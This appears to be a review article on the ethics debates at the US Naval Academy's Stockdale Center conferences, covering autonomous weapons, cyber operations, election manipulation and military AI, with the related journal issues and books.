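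A ban would also work only if people obeyed it. Lin notes that everyone ignored Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on the crossbow, but Lin also mentions the public campaign that led to the 1997 treaty against landmines.

Current US policy lies between Arkin's position and Sharkey's. Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, describes the Defense Department's directive of January 2023, which requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and holds any AI in them to the department's ethical principles. The directive does not ban these weapons, and the word "appropriate" leaves much to the discretion of the people in charge.

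### Singer on why people avoid the subject

Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, focused mainly on why so few people wanted to discuss what robots should be allowed to do. He gave seven reasons. Engineers and ethicists do not understand each other's fields. Enthusiasts forget how messy war is. Money determines who gets heard, and cultures disagree about what is acceptable. New weapons separate human decisions from their effects. Many people think ethics is a luxury in wartime, and many do not understand the science.

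Singer's evidence for the gap between fields includes a survey of 25 leading figures in robotics, chosen by the industry's trade association. Sixty percent said no when asked whether unmanned systems might cause any social, ethical or moral problems. He contrasted this with the Human Genome Project, which set aside 5 percent of its yearly budget for the ethical, legal and social questions its work raised.

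He quoted the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers on how military funding gradually draws academics into weapons work. A laboratory starts with harmless research on a military grant. When the grant comes up for renewal, the funder asks for a military example in the proposal, later for a real application, and then for visits to commanders. After ten or twenty years, the researcher considers their earlier scruples naive.

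Singer's other example involved the Stockdale Center, which had invited him the year before to give its annual ethics lecture to the students, on robots in war. The day before an event, the chief executive of a large private military company wrote to demand that the Center withdraw the invitation. US military reports had linked the company's employees to the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and Singer had argued in print that contractors should meet the same standards as soldiers. The Center had been courting the chief executive as a donor. It looked into the complaint and kept Singer on the programme.

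This is one man's account, and he plainly admires the Center, but it fits the 2009 recommendation against armed contractors. It also shows how much the outcome depended on the administrators, since Singer believed many other institutions would have given in.

The article relies too heavily on anecdotes, and a survey of 25 people is weak evidence about a whole industry. To show that people fear what they do not understand, Singer repeats an American official's story about a Pakistani elder who thought drones were the devil's work, and concludes that civilian casualties had nothing to do with the elder's view. The official was not a neutral witness, and people who understood drones well enough also objected to them. Olsthoorn cites reporting that many people in those areas considered drones dishonourable and cowardly, and a Taliban commander's claim that each strike brought him three or four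 suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families.

The special issue is itself partial evidence against Singer, since Arkin and Sharkey were both technical researchers who argued about ethics at length.

### The Routledge book

Timothy Demy, Lucas and Strawser later reprinted the articles in *Military Ethics and Emerging Technologies* (2014), a Routledge collection drawn from several issues of the journal. Only seven of the book's seventeen reprinted chapters come from the 2010 special issue, though people sometimes cite the book and the issue as if they were the same.

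| First published in the journal | Authors | In the 2014 book? |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 special issue, articles | Singer, Lin, Arkin, Strawser, Sharkey, Dipert, Cook | Yes |
| 2010 special issue, introduction and brief | Lucas; Barrett for the Stockdale Center | No |
| An earlier 2010 issue, on non-lethal weapons | Pauline Kaurin, Sjef Orbons | Yes |
| 2012, a reply to Arkin | Ryan Tonkens | Yes |
| 2013, on 3D printing | John Mark Mattox | Yes |
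| 2013 special issue on cyberwar | Barrett, Danks and Danks, Dipert, Eberle, Jenkins, Arquilla | Yes |

The conference covered non-lethal weapons, but the special issue has no article on them. The book fills that gap with the two papers from earlier in 2010. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, Strawser was the guest editor of the 2013 cyberwar issue, which helps to explain why six of the book's chapters come from it. The book's editors wrote a new introduction and left out the command brief, the only item in the special issue that is certain to have come from the conference.

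## How have later editions treated cyber operations and artificial intelligence?

The 2012 edition, "Warfare in a New Domain", met in late April and was about cyber operations, meaning the use of computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage an opponent. As the title suggests, the main question was whether the moral rules for war still cover conflict that has no battlefield and often no visible weapon. Bradley Strawser, who had defended drones in the 2010 special issue, spoke in a session on the ethics of applying force. Martin Libicki, who had written a book on deterring cyberattacks for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, took part in a panel on cyberwarfare.

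### Did the journal issue on cyberwar come from the conference?

Early in 2013 the *Journal of Military Ethics* published a 94-page special issue, "Cyberwar and Ethics". There is good reason to connect it to the conference. The Stockdale Center lists the issue among publications by its associated scholars because Strawser was the guest editor. Two other contributors, Randall Dipert and Chris Eberle, are on the same list. Edward Barrett's contribution, reprinted as *Warfare in a New Domain* (2014), has the same title as the conference.

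But the issue was not limited to conference papers. In its call for papers, which does not mention Annapolis, the Journal of Military Ethics invited anyone to submit work on the ethics of cyber war, from philosophy, law or human rights. Proposals were due on 2 July 2012 and finished papers on 1 August, about three months after the conference, and every article had to pass blind peer review. The conference probably encouraged Strawser to edit the issue and gave some authors a first audience.

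A shared title can be a stronger clue. Journal of Military Ethics' *Special issues* lists a 2023 issue on "Moral Virtue and Moral Injury", the theme of the 2019 edition. If that issue came from the conference, it took four years to appear.

### Do the old rules fit cyber operations?

Dipert thought that neither international law nor the just war tradition was enough to govern cyber conflict, because its objects and events are so unlike those of ordinary war. Barrett (2015) disagreed, arguing in *Reliable old wineskins* that the traditional criteria for going to war and for fighting it can provide all the ethical guidance that military cyber operations need. He started from the idea of liability to defensive harm. A person who is responsible for an unjust threat can lose the right not to be harmed, so someone who uses necessary and proportionate force to stop the threat does not wrong them.

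An invented case shows why this might carry over to computers. Suppose a hostile state's hackers are about to switch off the pumps that keep a city's tunnels dry. The defenders can wipe the hackers' servers, but a hospital uses the same machines. The defenders have to ask the same questions they would ask before bombing the building that houses the servers: whether the hackers are responsible for an unjust threat, whether cutting the connection would stop them with less damage, and whether the harm to patients would be excessive.

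Finding out who launched a cyberattack is often hard, but that is mostly a problem of evidence. The old criteria already require a state to know whom it is fighting. Dipert's position is stronger for attacks that cause no deaths or physical damage. The tradition developed around killing and destruction, and it gives less guidance on stolen files or altered bank records. Someone has to decide how serious such harm is before anyone can weigh a response against it.

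Cyber operations also raise the question of autonomy, which had dominated the 2010 special issue. In the 2013 issue, David and Joseph Danks asked whether automated responses are morally permissible during cyberwarfare. An attack can damage a network before anyone has time to read the warning. Requiring human approval for every response may therefore make the response too late, so defenders face a harder choice than most drone operators do.

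### Election manipulation and the grey zone

The 2017 edition was called "The Ethics of Future Conflict Scenarios". That title could cover autonomous weapons or many other subjects, and the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership's video list gives only the title.

The conference returned to cyber operations in 2021, when it met online. Barrett, George Lucas and the law professor Jens David Ohlin were on the seventh panel. Their subject was cyber operations and election manipulation, which the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership described as "often related activities in the grey zone".

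This edition did produce a book of proceedings, *Justice at the margins of war*, which Barrett (2023) edited for the Naval Institute Press. The French defence ministry's library catalogue lists the fourteen-chapter volume as the proceedings of the 2021 conference. Most guests from the online sessions wrote a chapter. Lucas wrote on how norms in cyber warfare had changed "from Stuxnet to Solar Winds", and Ohlin on election manipulation. Helen Frowe covered the ethics of force short of war, and Barrett proposed a framework for responding to grey-zone operations.

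The two cases in Lucas's title show how wide the subject is. Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Because it broke machinery, it is fairly easy to compare with a bombing raid. In 2020, Russian intelligence used updates from SolarWinds, an American software company, to get into US government networks. This looks more like spying, which states have long practised and rarely treated as a reason for war. It makes sense that the Center put espionage and the grey zone in the same conference, since an intruder who can read a network can often damage it too.

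Election manipulation is even further from the standard cases. A foreign government that spreads false stories before a vote may hurt nobody physically, but it interferes with a people's choice of who governs them. A military response would usually be disproportionate, but not responding invites more interference. The synopsis of *Justice at the Margins of War* describes ethical work on this kind of conflict as only just beginning. The 2021 edition therefore dealt with newer questions than the 2012 one, where participants could debate how far an established set of rules applied.

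### The 2022 edition on military AI

The 2022 edition was the only one entirely about artificial intelligence. The Stockdale Center organised it in association with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), and the speakers included officials responsible for AI across the armed forces. PRIO (2022) named these people, though its list may be incomplete.

| Speaker | Position at the time |
|---|---|
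| Michael Groen | Lieutenant general, director of the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| Brett Vaughan | Chief AI officer of the Navy |
| Joe Chapa | Lieutenant colonel, chief responsible AI ethics officer for the Department of the Air Force |
| Dave Barnes | Chief AI ethics officer, Army AI Integration Center |
| Jennifer Edgin | Assistant deputy commandant for information, Marine Corps headquarters |
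| Paul Scharre | Author of *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons |
| Missy Cummings | Professor of engineering, Duke University |
| Mitt Regan | Professor of jurisprudence, Georgetown University |
| Jovana Davidovic | Associate professor of philosophy, University of Iowa |
| Greg Reichberg and Henrik Syse | Researchers at PRIO |

Nearly half of them were working out how the military should buy and use AI, whereas the 2010 special issue came mostly from academics arguing about machines that did not yet exist. Two of the officials had ethics in their job titles. PRIO's short account gives names and positions but not arguments, so it is unclear whether they defended their services' plans or described problems with them. The research around the conference provides better evidence.

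PRIO's part came from a project led by Reichberg, which ran from January 2020 to December 2023 with a grant from the Research Council of Norway. According to PRIO's *Warring with Machines*, the project aimed to develop moral guidelines for AI in physical combat, cyber operations and strategic planning, and focused on the people who serve alongside the machines. It drew on virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from a person's character and habits rather than from rules or consequences.

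That approach suits the Stockdale Center, whose 2009 case against armed contractors also rested partly on character. In 2010, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey debated whether a machine could obey the laws of war, whereas the Norwegian project examined what happens to an officer's judgment after years of working with software that recommends the answer.

The conference gained a close foreign partner and a new approach, but several of the people were the same. Barrett and Lucas were members of the project, as was Barnes, the Army's AI ethics officer. The Norwegian Defence University College's page *Warring with Machines* describes a subproject on people who use AI-based tools in cyber operations. Kirsi Helkala led it, and its other researchers were Lucas and James Cook, who had written on cyberwar for the 2010 special issue.

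### Papers from the conference and the project

In 2023 Helkala, Lucas, Barrett and Syse edited a collection of papers for the journal *Frontiers in Big Data*. Their introduction, *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations*, explains that most of the papers began as talks at the McCain Conference, at meetings in Rome, or at the yearly conferences of the International Society for Military Ethics, and that others came from an open call. The editors do not say where each paper was presented, so it is only a reasonable guess that Regan and Davidovic, who both spoke in Annapolis, presented their work there.

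The introduction covers ten papers, including one by Regan and Davidovic that the journal published separately. Their paper is about properly preparing and testing AI-enabled weapons before a war begins, which puts much of the moral responsibility on people who never see a battlefield. Testers should find out on a range if a system cannot tell a rifle from a farm tool in poor light, because a commander who discovers this in combat has few good options.

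Sigurd Hovd, a doctoral researcher on the PRIO project, wrote the paper that best represents its approach. He was concerned with "ethical deskilling", the loss of moral skill that may follow when people stop exercising it. A simple version of the worry is that a machine takes over a decision and the officer gets out of practice, much as a driver who always follows the satnav forgets the way. Hovd's account is different, and it has three steps:

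1. Military virtues are moral virtues, but institutions and technology shape them.
2. Professional roles and institutional structures are therefore part of what makes these virtues what they are. They are more than the setting in which a good officer happens to work.
3. So the most likely source of ethical deskilling is a change in those roles and structures.

An officer might review targets proposed by the same software in two different headquarters. In the first, she has an hour for each target, can ask an analyst where the information came from, and must sign a written reason for approving it. In the second, she has a minute, no analyst, and a commander who wants to know why she is slower than her colleagues. On Hovd's view, the second headquarters has removed part of what makes up good judgment in her job, and an ethics course would not restore it.

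This is a useful correction for an academy that puts so much effort into individual character, and it gives commanders something practical to change, such as the time allowed for a review. But the argument is philosophical. It identifies where a loss of skill would come from, and researchers would still have to measure whether officers who work with AI judge worse than those who do not. PRIO's *Tools of War and Virtue* describes Hovd's wider thesis, which consists of four articles on how far a person's capacity to act morally depends on other people. One of them considers what that dependence would mean for the idea of an artificial moral agent.

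Reichberg and Syse (2024), in *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use*, distinguish two functions of AI on the battlefield. It can collect data and recommend targets to a person who decides, or it can attack without direct human intervention after commanders delegate the decision to it. Only the second is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. The officer with one minute per target is formally in the first situation, but in practice she may be close to the second. A ban on autonomous weapons that ignores recommendation software would not cover her case.

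Many people call for "meaningful human control" over AI-enabled weapons. Davidovic's paper examined what that control is supposed to achieve, which affects what kind is needed. If the purpose is to prevent mistakes, a person should step in only where people do better than the machine, and a slow or tired reviewer could make things worse. If the purpose is to have someone to hold responsible, the person needs enough knowledge and authority to deserve the blame. A human who presses a button on a screen full of recommendations may serve neither purpose. Davidovic, a senior fellow at the Stockdale Center, also expressed doubts about simple demands for human approval in an article called "What's Wrong with Wanting a Human in the Loop?"

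Other papers returned to disputes from 2010. Sharkey had asked who is to blame for an autonomous weapon's mistakes, and Taylor Smith proposed treating responsibility as collective. That would deal with the "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a result that no one seems answerable for it. Collective responsibility is a plausible account of who is at fault, though a court or a victim's family may still want to know which person should pay or go to prison.

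Kahn suggested criteria for when an attack with AI-enhanced weapons could respect human dignity, a possibility Robert Sparrow had doubted. Dean considered how much respect developers owe public opinion, which is often very sceptical of these weapons. Disgust alone is a poor guide to what is wrong, but a military that answers to voters has a reason to take their attitudes seriously even when it thinks they are mistaken.

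The remaining papers went beyond the weapon and its operator. Rowe compared the ethics of different AI methods, which people easily overlook when they treat "AI" as one thing. Metcalf examined how deeply political the military ethics of AI is in China. Fisher argued that the armed forces should consider gender in training and policy on cyber operations and AI, partly because of stereotypes about who becomes a cyber-engineer.

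The 2022 conference took place several months before ChatGPT was released, and the introduction to the collection is mainly about drones, swarms, malware detection and the analysis of large data sets, for which the editors cite the war in Ukraine. Hovd's and Davidovic's arguments are about people and institutions, so they apply easily to newer systems. Syse has since moved on to a project on ethical risk management for AI-enabled weapons, which runs from January 2025 to June 2028 according to PRIO's *Henrik Syse* page.

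### AI after 2022

The 2024 edition, on liberal democracy, treated AI as a political problem. One question was whether AI and social media threaten liberal democracy. According to the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership, Davidovic, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein and the *Atlantic* writer Graeme Wood, who was a fellow at the Center that year, discussed this question. Sunstein had written *#Republic*, a book about divided democracy in the age of social media. The subject overlaps with Ohlin's in 2021, but a country's own citizens and companies can do this kind of damage without a foreign state, and the military then has little or no role in stopping it.

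By then the Center was doing much of its work on AI outside the conference. In June 2024 it ran two sessions of a summer workshop on ethics and leadership in the age of generative AI. Thirty-six teachers took part, four of them from other service academies. The Center also had a phone-based exercise for midshipmen, set in the South China Sea, about what AI can and cannot add to decisions in battle. These activities probably reach more future officers than a panel does, since each teacher can reuse the material with new classes.

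There is no sign of the 2024 proceedings that the Center had promised for late that year. The schedule was ambitious, since the volume from the 2021 conference did not come out until March 2023. The 2024 book may be late, may have a title that doesn't mention the conference, or may have been dropped.

The Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership's 2025 agenda, on the law of war, had one panel on nuclear weapons and another on human shields, but no session on AI. AI returned in 2026, when the theme was great power conflict, as half of a panel called "AI & supersoldiers". The agenda lists Davidovic, probably to speak on AI, and Emanuel, probably on enhanced soldiers, but does not show what either of them said.

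In the 2023 collection, Moreno and colleagues wrote about research on soldiers whose bodies or brains are connected to AI. They discussed threats to these soldiers' health and "cognitive liberty", roughly a person's control over their own mind, and the trouble they might have fitting into their units and later into civilian life. Patrick Lin raised the same worry about enhanced veterans in 2010. But AI makes the question of consent harder, because a soldier who agrees to wear a device may not know what later software will do with it and may not be free to take it off.
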